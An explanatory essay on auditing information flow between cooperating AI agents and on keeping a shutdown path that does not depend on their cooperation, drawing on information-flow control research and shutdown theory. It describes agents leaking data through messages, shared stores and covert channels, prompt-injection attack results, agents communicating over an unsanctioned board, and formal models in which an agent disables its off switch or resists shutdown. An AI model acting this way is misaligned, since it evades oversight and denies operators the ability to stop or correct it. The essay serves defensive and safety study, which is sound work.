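# Auditing what cooperating AI agents tell one another, and keeping a way to shut them down that does not need their help

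## What AI agents pass to one another, and what it takes to stop them

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model plans and carries out actions towards a goal set by a person. Organisations increasingly run several agents on one job, and these agents exchange instructions, files and data faster than any person could read them. This makes it hard to find out afterwards what passed between the agents, and to stop them when something goes wrong. Organisations are adopting agents faster than they are solving either problem. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while only 21% claimed a mature way of governing them.

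### Agents, harnesses and orchestrators

A language model by itself only takes in and returns text, so it needs other software to act. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses "agent" in its glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, for the model together with everything that lets it act in a loop. The harness runs the loop by calling the model, handling its tool calls and determining when the loop ends. A tool call is a structured request, such as "open this file" or "send this email", that the model writes and the harness executes. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together.

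An agent's tool calls pass through its harness, so engineers can record them there. They can also stop the agent there, because a model does nothing unless software calls it. Engineers can't rely on the record or the shutdown if the agent can alter its own harness.

An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. Agents can form a system without one. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, counts agents as a multi-agent system if they coordinate with one another or adapt to one another's behaviour. It starts from the premise that individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system. Each agent's decisions depend on what the others do, so testing one agent alone cannot show how the group will behave.

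A hypothetical firm has three agents. A planner takes requests from staff and assigns the work. A records agent can read 500 customer files but cannot contact anyone outside the firm. A mail agent can write to outsiders but cannot open the files. On paper this separation is sensible, since no single agent can both read a customer's file and send it out. One day a customer's details reach an outsider anyway. If they came from the files, they must have passed from one agent to another.

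### Three ways information moves between agents

The most obvious way for agents to pass on information is a direct message. The planner asks the records agent for a delivery date, the records agent replies with the customer's whole file, and the planner pastes the reply into its instructions to the mail agent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a similar case in a healthcare workflow. A scheduling agent's appointment confirmation to the user leaked nothing, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. A reviewer who read only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

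To measure how often agents leak sensitive data, El Yagoubi and colleagues ran five language models through 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario held 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three, and any other field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak. When several agents worked together, messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, shared memory in 46.7% and final outputs in 27.2%. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9%. The researchers conclude that an audit of final outputs alone misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs (68.9% minus 27.2%). As a share of the runs that leaked, it is about 60%.

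These rates depend on a strict rule that counts a needless field as a leak even when it only moves between two agents of the same organisation. They also come from models that are several generations old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Single agents leaked more in their final outputs (43.2%) than groups did, so splitting up the work had a benefit as well as a drawback. With newer models too, an inspector who reads only the final output cannot see the messages the agents exchanged.

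The second route is a shared store, such as a folder, database or memory, that one agent writes to and another reads later. The records agent might save its working notes to a project folder, where the mail agent finds them two days later. Such notes have no addressee, and their writer may never learn who read them. Even an empty file can carry information. Gradient Institute recounts a public experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had been corrupted, and they put all their effort into recovering it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

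In the third route, one agent changes something in the world and another observes the change and draws a conclusion, without any message or document passing between them. Gradient Institute gives the example of two pricing agents from competing firms that watch each other's prices, match every increase and end up above the competitive level without exchanging messages. In the three-agent firm, the records agent might suspend a customer's deliveries because the file shows unpaid bills. The mail agent, which can see the delivery calendar, notices the gap and tells a supplier that the customer appears to be short of money, revealing a fact from the file even though none of its text was passed on.

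### Which records would show the route

Logging, tracing, monitoring and auditing are easily confused. Logging means recording events, such as messages and tool calls, in time order. Tracing links those entries so that a reader can see which event led to which, though some authors, including Anthropic, also use "trace" for the complete record of one run. Monitoring means watching events while the agents are still running, early enough to intervene. Auditing means using the records afterwards to reconstruct what the system did and check it against rules.

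Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Auditable Agents* that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Their goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. They divide auditability into five conditions, ranging from whether the record shows what happened to whether anyone could have altered it unnoticed. This is a position paper, and they concede that they have not yet carried out a complete audit on a single deployed system.

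An auditor at the three-agent firm would naturally start with the email that was sent. The mail server's log shows when it left and for which address, and a stored copy shows the details it contained, but neither shows where the mail agent got them. The access log of the customer files shows that the records agent opened this customer's file the same morning, perhaps along with thirty others. Together, the two logs justify only a suspicion that the records agent supplied the details. It may have had a good reason to open the file, and the mail agent may have copied the details from an old email in the customer's own correspondence.

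To settle the matter, an auditor needs records of what happened in between. These should include the content, sender and recipient of each direct message, and every read and write in the shared folder, with the version of the file that each agent saw. The full input that the mail agent's model received before it drafted the email is especially useful, because any private detail that the model did not invent or guess must have been in that input. The delivery-calendar route is the hardest to show, because the auditor would need to know that the records agent changed the calendar, that the change depended on the file, and that the mail agent then looked at the calendar.

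Wang and colleagues sort agent logs by where they observe the system, and their categories fit this search well. Invocation-level logs capture single calls to models and tools, so they would record the opening of the file and the sending of the email. Communication-level logs capture messages and hand-offs, where the missing steps between those two events would appear. Execution-level logs tie separate events to the same job. The content of an entry matters as much as its place, because an entry that gives only a time and a status shows that two agents communicated but not what they passed on. Engineers must also choose the capture point, where software observes and records an event. Capturing events inside the agent's own software makes more of its internal steps visible, while capturing them at a boundary such as a gateway shows only what crosses it.

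In practice, logs often don't show how one agent's output reached or affected another. *EAIR* (2026), a study of interaction risks in enterprise systems, examined 100 records of multi-agent runs from seven software frameworks and found at least one step with no explicit recipient in every record. At such a step, an auditor can see that an agent produced some text but has to guess who received it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes another gap, using mortgage underwriting as an example. One agent assesses credit, another verifies income, a third values the property and a fourth decides, and each keeps a log in its own database. Even if every log is complete, no one can reconstruct the decision, because nothing connects an entry in one database to its consequence in the next. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk management for agents, recommends logging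 every message between agents with its time, the sender's role and the context, and recording each hand-off from a planner to the agents after it.

Logging more events does not help if the logs lack a field the auditor needs. Suppose the firm has a rule that no customer data may leave without a staff member's approval, but its logs have no field for approvals. The auditor then cannot tell whether the rule was followed. Nian and colleagues treat this as a third verdict, "undecidable", alongside compliance and violation. They also describe broken chains of responsibility, in which a log records which agent acted last but not which agent gave it the task. At the firm, such a log would point the auditor to the mail agent even when the planner's instructions were at fault.

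Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that even when tools make every event visible, reviewers must still work out which actions and files bear on a given conclusion. A log that shows the customer's details at each step also creates a privacy risk, because it is one more copy of those details. El Yagoubi and colleagues accordingly include logs among their seven channels through which data can leak.

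### Stopping the same three agents

Suppose staff at the firm notice the email and halt the planner, which then assigns no further work. But the mail agent still has 40 messages in its queue, and the mail server still accepts its login. The agent's loop does not depend on the planner, so it keeps sending the messages.

Staff could ask the mail agent to stop, but a request works only if the recipient acts on it. Many of the standard controls in agent software are requests of this kind. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Its reference page *Class CancelTaskRequestParams* calls task cancellation "cooperative", meaning that the server must acknowledge the request but has no obligation to stop. For ordinary requests, the protocol's draft rules advise the server to stop, but let it ignore the notice if the request is unknown, already complete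 or impossible to cancel. The notice can also arrive after the work is done. *Cancellation*, the protocol's guide for the Ruby programming language, explains that the software "does not forcibly terminate tool code", so a long-running tool has to check for the cancellation and exit by itself. Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents give one another tasks, works similarly, and pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, a page of client documentation, warns that success is not guaranteed.

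There are ordinary engineering reasons for this. Some operations are unsafe to interrupt halfway, and others finish before the notice arrives. But this makes an acknowledgement weak evidence that anything has stopped. If the recipient is an agent, its model also might not comply.

An enforced stop takes effect whatever the agent does. Staff can stop the mail agent this way by ending its process, revoking its credentials, cutting its network connection or deleting its queue. The shutdown path is everything that must work between the decision to stop the agents and confirmation that they have stopped. It is independent of the agents if no step needs an agent to act and no agent can change any part of it.

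Which measure works depends on where the 40 messages are. Anduril, a defence technology company, makes a similar distinction in its developer documentation. A task that has not yet gone to an agent is cancelled at once, but once the task has been sent, the agent determines whether it can be cancelled. If the messages are still waiting in a queue outside the mail agent, staff can delete them. If the mail agent has already taken them, staff must end its process or revoke its credentials. If the mail server has accepted them for delivery, neither step will stop them, and staff must act on the server itself.

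A stop can also be either graceful or immediate. In a graceful stop, the agent finishes its current step, saves its state and then exits, and more emails may leave in the meantime. An immediate stop cuts the agent off wherever it is, which can leave work half done, with perhaps 17 messages sent and no list of which ones. Either kind of stop can be requested or enforced. For example, staff can ask an agent to stop instantly, or they can give it ten seconds to finish before software ends its process. a2akit's *Cancellation*, the documentation of a small open-source library, describes a way to combine a request with enforcement. The worker program checks at intervals whether someone has cancelled its task, and if it doesn't stop in time, a forced cancellation follows.

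Stopping a group of agents is harder than stopping a single agent several times. Staff need a complete list of the agents, including any that other agents started. They also need to decide which to stop first. At the firm, that should be the mail agent, since only it can reach outsiders. Staff must prevent restarts too, because an orchestrator that finds a worker missing may assign the work to a new one. If the mail agent belonged to a contractor, the firm might be unable to enforce a stop.

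Each of these decisions relies on records. Staff learned from a record that details had left, and a trace of the route would show whether to stop the mail agent alone or all three. Records are also the only way to confirm whether the stop worked. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the end state. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the mail agent's message that it has stopped proves little. A mail server log with no new messages after the stop, together with an empty queue and a rejected login, is much better evidence.

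The way staff stop an agent can also damage the records. If the mail agent keeps its own log and staff end its process abruptly, the last entries, which would show how many of the 40 messages went out, may never reach the disk. A log kept by the mail server would survive the agent's shutdown.

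## What the theory of information flow can and cannot guarantee

Information-flow control is an older method that aims to block leaks as they happen, while logs help an auditor reconstruct them afterward. Software labels data, for example as "confidential", copies the label to everything derived from that data, and blocks the result from being sent to anyone who isn't allowed to have it.

The three-agent firm had only access control, and a customer's details leaked even though no agent exceeded its permissions. Denning (1976) had identified this weakness in the computers of her day in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Access controls governed who could open a file, but they did not account for the routes information could take when users with different permissions worked together.

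### How labels combine

Denning's model needs a set of labels, a rule for which label may flow to which, and a way to label anything computed from several inputs. If a program computes c from a and b, the operation is secure only if

label(a) ⊔ label(b) ≤ label(c)

Here ⊔ combines two labels and ≤ means "may flow to". With two labels, public and confidential, the combined label is the stricter one, so anything derived even partly from confidential data is confidential.

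Sometimes neither of two labels is stricter than the other. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of one text that users A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read something derived from both. In general, the result takes the mildest label that is at least as strict as every input's label. A lattice is, roughly, an ordered set of labels in which any two can be combined this way.

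Denning also required that if the flow rule lets a program copy a to b and b to c, it must also let the program copy a to c. Otherwise the program could get around the rule by copying a to c through b. So a sequence of operations is secure whenever each single operation is secure, and software can check the messages between agents one at a time, without knowing the information's whole route.

Suppose the firm labels its customer files confidential and every outside address public. Staff ask the planner to tell a courier when a customer's delivery is due.

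| Event | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| The planner receives the request | Planner: public |
| The planner asks the records agent for the date | Message: public |
| The records agent opens the customer's file | Records agent: confidential |
| The records agent replies | Reply: confidential |
| The planner reads the reply | Planner: confidential |
| The planner instructs the mail agent | Mail agent: confidential |
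| The mail agent tries to email the courier | Email: confidential; address: public; the software refuses to send |

The refusal comes from the software that executes the mail agent's tool calls, so it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. It also does not require anyone to spot the customer's details in the text. The shared folder works the same way, because the records agent's notes still have their label when the mail agent opens them two days later.

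The delivery calendar is a harder case. If the records agent suspends a customer's deliveries because of unpaid bills, software can label the changed entry. But if the customer has paid, the agent changes nothing, so the software has no change to label. The mail agent can still infer from the unchanged calendar that the customer has paid. Denning calls this an implicit flow and gives the example "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who knows that b was not 0 beforehand can look at b afterwards and tell whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. Labels that change only when a statement runs miss this, so she had a compiler check the program in advance for every object that a branch might change. A compiler can't do the same for a language model, because the model's decisions do not appear as branches in readable code.

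Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition of security that covers implicit flows too. They called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To check this for a group G, take any sequence of commands w, delete the commands that G issued, and run what remains. Every user u in the other group must see the same output both times:

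output(u, w) = output(u, w without G's commands)

If G is the records agent and the other group is everyone outside the firm, noninterference rules out the calendar leak, because the supplier's email depends on what the records agent did. It also rules out telling the courier the delivery date, which comes from the same file. Goguen and Meseguer provided a way to allow such disclosures. Unlike Denning, they did not assume that permitted flows chain together, so a policy can let data pass from the files to a reviewer and from the reviewer to outsiders, but not directly from the files to outsiders.

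### Why labels spread until they block useful work

The last row of the table would be the same if the records agent had replied with nothing but the delivery date, because the rule depends only on where the data came from, not on what it contains. A conventional program keeps its data in separate variables, so software can track which inputs a result depends on. In a language model, any part of the context may influence any word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem. For now, a cautious system has to give the output the labels of all the inputs. After the planner receives one confidential reply, everything it writes is treated as confidential, so it can't have the mail agent send out even harmless information such as the firm's holiday hours.

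Costa and colleagues measured how enforcing a related kind of label affects the share of tasks an agent completes. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. They are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read. The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with such attacks. Without an attack, an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. When software enforced the labels, those rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%. The rate for travel tasks did not fall, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context.

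How far a label spreads also depends on which agents talk to each other. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents carrying out tasks of up to 20 tool calls, and measured the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The share was highest when a hub, like the firm's planner, relayed every message, because the hub picks up the label of whatever it relays. In groups of five agents with four sensitive calls, the share was about five percentage points higher with a hub than in an ideal arrangement where agents contact one another directly.

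Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, and so did adding agents. But more agents can mean many more direct links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls under a sensitive label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't solve the problem. Their simulation contained no language model and counted labelled calls, some of which a real policy would allow, so it is better evidence for how the arrangements rank than for how much work a real firm would lose.

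### Ways to contain a label

An engineer can keep labelled data out of the planner's context. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model has tools but never sees untrusted data, and a second model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the ban on tools by letting a subagent use them within the limits of its label. The subagent's answer comes back sealed, and the main agent takes on the label only if it reads the answer. *APPA* (2026) runs a risky call in a child branch, where the label stays with the child. At the firm, the planner would get a reference to the records agent's reply and pass the reference on without reading the reply. The software would still block the file from being emailed, but the planner would not take on the label and could do other work.

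The firm could get the delivery date to the courier, which separate contexts do not do, by restricting the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label and rank types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, a choice from a fixed list can carry somewhat more, and free text has no limit. A date within the next 32 days carries five bits. A policy could release such a date while refusing free text from the same file. The date could still be wrong, because the type limits how much information an answer can carry but does not ensure that the answer is true.

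The last resort is to remove the label, which security researchers call declassification, and systems differ in who may do it. *Agent libOS* (2026) allows each release only once and ties it to one sender, one destination, the exact content and the versions of the sources. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model supply evidence about a label but never clear one. *GIF* (2026) estimates which passages of the context influenced an action, highlights them, and has a language model judge whether the flow is acceptable. Letting a model judge should block legitimate work less often, but the decision is then only as reliable as the model. A human reviewer can err as well, and would have to read quickly to keep up with the agents.

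### FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built several of these ideas into FIDES. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the agent's current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model can send a colleague the three latest emails by fetching them into a variable and passing it to the messaging tool, without reading them. If the task needs a summary, a separate model without tools writes it into another variable. The agent can read a variable's contents when it has to, but its context then takes on the variable's label. Before each tool call, software checks the labels against a policy.

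In the AgentDojo attacks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without policy checks. Hiding data in variables cut this to 21. With the checks on, none succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent. (These counts leave out cases that the researchers inspected by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored.) The policy checks therefore brought successful attacks down to zero, while FIDES let the agent complete more tasks under those checks, averaging 50% across the four task environments against 42% for the ordinary agent. Without checks, the ordinary agent completed 84%.

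Much of that loss comes from the model. FIDES completed only 61% of tasks even with its checks off, so hiding data in variables lowered completion more than the checks did. The researchers found that GPT-4o often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 points. Both models are old, and current ones would probably lose less.

The security result has a weakness that better models won't fix. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. A firm has to choose its labels without that knowledge. The researchers also left restricted answer types out of the version they tested, so the experiment does not show how well they work.

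CaMeL, which Google DeepMind also published in 2025, turns the plan into a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts facts from untrusted documents. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy function checks these records before allowing or denying each tool call. An instruction hidden in a document can corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

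*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The 29 may understate what CaMeL can do, because the rerun had to adapt CaMeL to the benchmark and its authors had an interest in the comparison. Even so, FIDES also allowed no successful attacks and left many tasks unfinished.

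Writing the plan as code also lets people inspect it before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate a CaMeL plan into a finite set of states and check every path through it, for example to confirm that no path isolates a computer without approval. They return any bad path to the model so that it can repair the plan. The method is conservative and may reject safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) expresses doubt that such analysis can yield strong guarantees about information flow, because a Python program can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from its text.

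FIDES provides a guarantee that Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It stops labelled data from flowing directly to a forbidden place, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive in practice because it would effectively forbid almost any public action after the agent has read a secret. They also assume a trustworthy model and an outside attacker. If the model were itself the attacker, this indirect leak would matter more, because the model chooses the order of the calls.

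A stronger proof exists for a narrower setting. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), Garby and colleagues (2026) designed a small programming language with built-in labels and calls to language models, and proved a form of noninterference for it. The proof does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes.

### Labels that cross from one agent to another

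FIDES and CaMeL mainly protect a single agent that uses tools. Several systems from 2026 extend the labels to messages between agents. SafeFlow treats agents, tools and stores as points in a network and copies labels along every link, whether an agent messages another agent or retrieves a stored document. A label stays on the data until an explicit rule releases it. The default policy has seven labels, including two for sensitive reads and access to credentials, and others for dangerous actions such as sending data outside or running code.

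*MNC* (2026), short for minimum-necessary communication, adds a limit on content. Permission to read a record does not entitle an agent to repeat all of it. In the paper's example, one agent knows why someone is unavailable for a meeting, but the agent arranging the meeting needs only a time that works. Software enforces these limits on messages, tool calls, forwarded data, memory and logs. Denning warned that even a record of refused operations can reveal confidential data, so a firm that logs every refusal should restrict who reads the log.

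*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) reports a test that shows a limit of all such systems. Agent A read an untrusted instruction and passed it to agent B, which then attempted a critical action. When the message went through the checking software, the label went with it and the software blocked the action. When A instead paraphrased the instruction over a side route that the software did not handle, the paper lists the case as "not covered" by the guarantee. It argues that a fully checked deployment has no such side route. That is true by definition, so the firm still has to make sure that its own deployment is fully checked.

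### Channels that nobody listed

That task is older than Denning's model. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. He noted that the customer can tell from the output if the program does its job badly, but generally sees no sign if it leaks data. He sorted the possible leaks into storage, such as files that others can read; legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service; and covert channels, which aren't meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's load.

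Total isolation would solve the problem, but a program that can't call on anything else is rarely useful. Lampson's alternative was to list every channel and block each one, though he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought that engineers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. Denning left covert channels out of her model, and Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the size of network packets.

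Lampson's easier option was to accept some leakage and limit how much a channel can carry, which depends on how many choices the sender has. If an agent can freely choose among 16 equally good wordings of a message, the choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A hundred such messages can carry 400 bits, or 50 bytes, about as much as a short line of text. Singling out one of the firm's 500 customers takes only nine bits, so three messages would be enough. These figures are upper limits, not evidence that any agent uses the channel. A fixed template with no free choice of wording reduces this capacity to zero. Restricting answer types also helps, but the possible leakage adds up across answers, so a policy that allows yes-or-no answers should also require a count of them.

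MNC found that redacting messages between agents still left a substantial signal from which a reader could infer private facts, so information can get through even when no agent is trying to pass it secretly.

At the firm, a guarantee could cover direct messages, the shared folder and outgoing mail if software checks all of them and someone has labelled the files correctly. It could also cover changes to the delivery calendar once someone adds it to the list of channels. It would not cover information conveyed through the timing of emails or the choice among permitted wordings, and Goguen and Meseguer's model also leaves out anything people learn outside the system. If the agents find a channel that the firm did not list, the data they send through it carries no label and the software cannot block it. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes to its entries, would not help because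 it would have no entry for the exchange. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Gregory and colleagues cite as a reason for stronger controls, OpenAI's agents communicated over shared channels, including an unsanctioned message board.

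## What the theory of shutdown says about relying on an agent's consent

If agents can exchange data through an unlisted channel, staff may learn of a problem only when it is well under way, and they then have to stop the agents. They can ask the agents to stop or cut them off without their help. One advantage of asking is that an agent may know best which steps are half finished and which other agents it has started, so a willing agent can leave its work in order and tell staff what else to stop. A willing agent also has no reason to look for weaknesses in the controls.

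Consent matters only if the agent could have refused. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example of a system that can't refuse. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way to prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. If an agent knows it can be shut down and has tools it could use to interfere, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants. Words such as "wants" and "believes" here describe how an agent acts and make no claim about its inner life.

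### When an agent does better by deferring

Most goals give an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a reason to accept shutdown. In its model, a robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure whether the action it is considering is good. It can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off; or switch itself off.

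Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot gains by deferring because the human stops it in exactly the cases where it would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a human who judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

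People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever way the action would have turned out, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. At an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 7.9, so the robot leaves the switch alone. At 25%, it is worth 6.25, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

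The limit also depends on how confident the robot is. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, it defers only while e is below about 2%. If it is certain, it acts whenever there is any chance that the human will make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. An agent that is confident for bad reasons would not offer one to a competent adult either.

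So the agent's consent depends on its beliefs about the action and about the person giving the order. Even if staff are right, the agent must also believe that they probably are. This holds beyond the numbers in the example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that it depends on five statistics of those beliefs and errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a stricter requirement, that once a person has ordered a shutdown, blocking it must always be the worse option for the agent. The robot in the example fails this requirement when e exceeds 2/11.

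Designers could make an agent less confident so that it defers more readily. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about an action's value only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself.

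Agents that work together do have other sources, and a stop order may reach them indirectly. At the three-agent firm, the mail agent might receive the order in a message from the planner. Developers train agents to distrust such instructions as a defence against prompt injection, so a cautious mail agent could doubt that the order came from staff. This doubt would have the same effect on its choice as a high e.

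### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

The robot in the off-switch game has the right goal, but Thornley considers agents whose goals may be wrong, since developers can't yet reliably train an agent to do what people want. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

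The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The theorem has six conditions, most of which describe ordinary consistent choice. The agent's ranking of two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. It prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers. It does not mind how probability is divided between outcomes it values equally, and it thinks at least one step ahead. The sixth condition is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button in itself. An agent that meets all six conditions will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

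This would be harmless if agents had no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents usually will have one. It assumes that preferences are complete, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or values them exactly equally. If it values them equally, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. In Thornley's example, an agent might discover anywhere from 0 to 5 facts in a short run, and the same in a long run, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent always prefers more facts between runs of the same length, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one.

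Tampering usually takes time and resources, which might deter an agent. But the third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, as a useful agent should, and sees no value in an extra step in which it finds nothing. Then it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the second step. An impatient agent would sacrifice less, but it is of little use for long tasks.

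An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of these conditions, so Thornley treats them as a list of places to look for a solution. The obvious candidate is to train the agent to dislike tampering, but he doubts that anyone could verify the result. Developers can penalise the forms of tampering they think of, but the agent may learn to avoid only those and still be willing, for example, to persuade another agent to interfere. The aversion may also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

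Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would prefer to eat something foul off the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request gives an agent evidence that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that cares what people want will also see a difference between tampering before a request and tampering in defiance of one, so it violates the sixth condition. Concluding that agents will resist shutdown when much is at stake requires the further assumption that they will badly misunderstand what people want or care little about it.

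Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and conclude that it will probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad also rejects this argument, replying that agents do apply what they learned in training to new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier theorems by Turner and colleagues, that a result about most variations of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave.

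These objections show that the theorems should not be taken as a forecast, but they do not give staff a reason to rely on consent. Thorstad's agent stops because it believes the request is well founded or because it cares about the people making it. Whether a given model does either has to be tested, and results have varied with the model and the wording of the instructions.

### Training agents to ignore how long they run

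Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. They would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's run up to its shutdown. A fact-finding agent that satisfies POST prefers five facts to four if both runs end at the same time. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts either contains, and picks between them at random.

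An agent that chose at random whether to obey a stop order would be useless. In practice, though, agents choose between actions that change how likely an early or late shutdown is, and seldom between a run certain to be short and one certain to be long. If the agent also won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it doesn't rank, it becomes what Thornley calls neutral, and compares its options separately for each possible run length. For example, if staff have ordered a fact-finding agent to stop, resisting would take effort that could have produced one more fact.

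| Agent's choice | Facts if shutdown is early | Facts if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Average facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of facts resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields more facts whether the run ends early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2). It acts like a person who is sure that nothing they do can change when they will die. The proposal's main attraction is that this result doesn't depend on the agent having a good goal. If it works, developers can make mistakes about the goal and still shut the agent down to correct them.

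Researchers have started to test whether they can train agents this way. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to move around small grids in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, which describes the results as "some initial evidence". Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They gave a Qwen model and a Llama model an unfamiliar task in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. They report that training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. That is a large improvement, but a model that does so three times in ten is still far from the agent in the theory, which never does.

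No one has yet shown that neutrality holds in far more capable agents and in situations unlike their training. The argument also works only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. It usually does, but not when the most convenient way of doing the task also happens to block shutdown.

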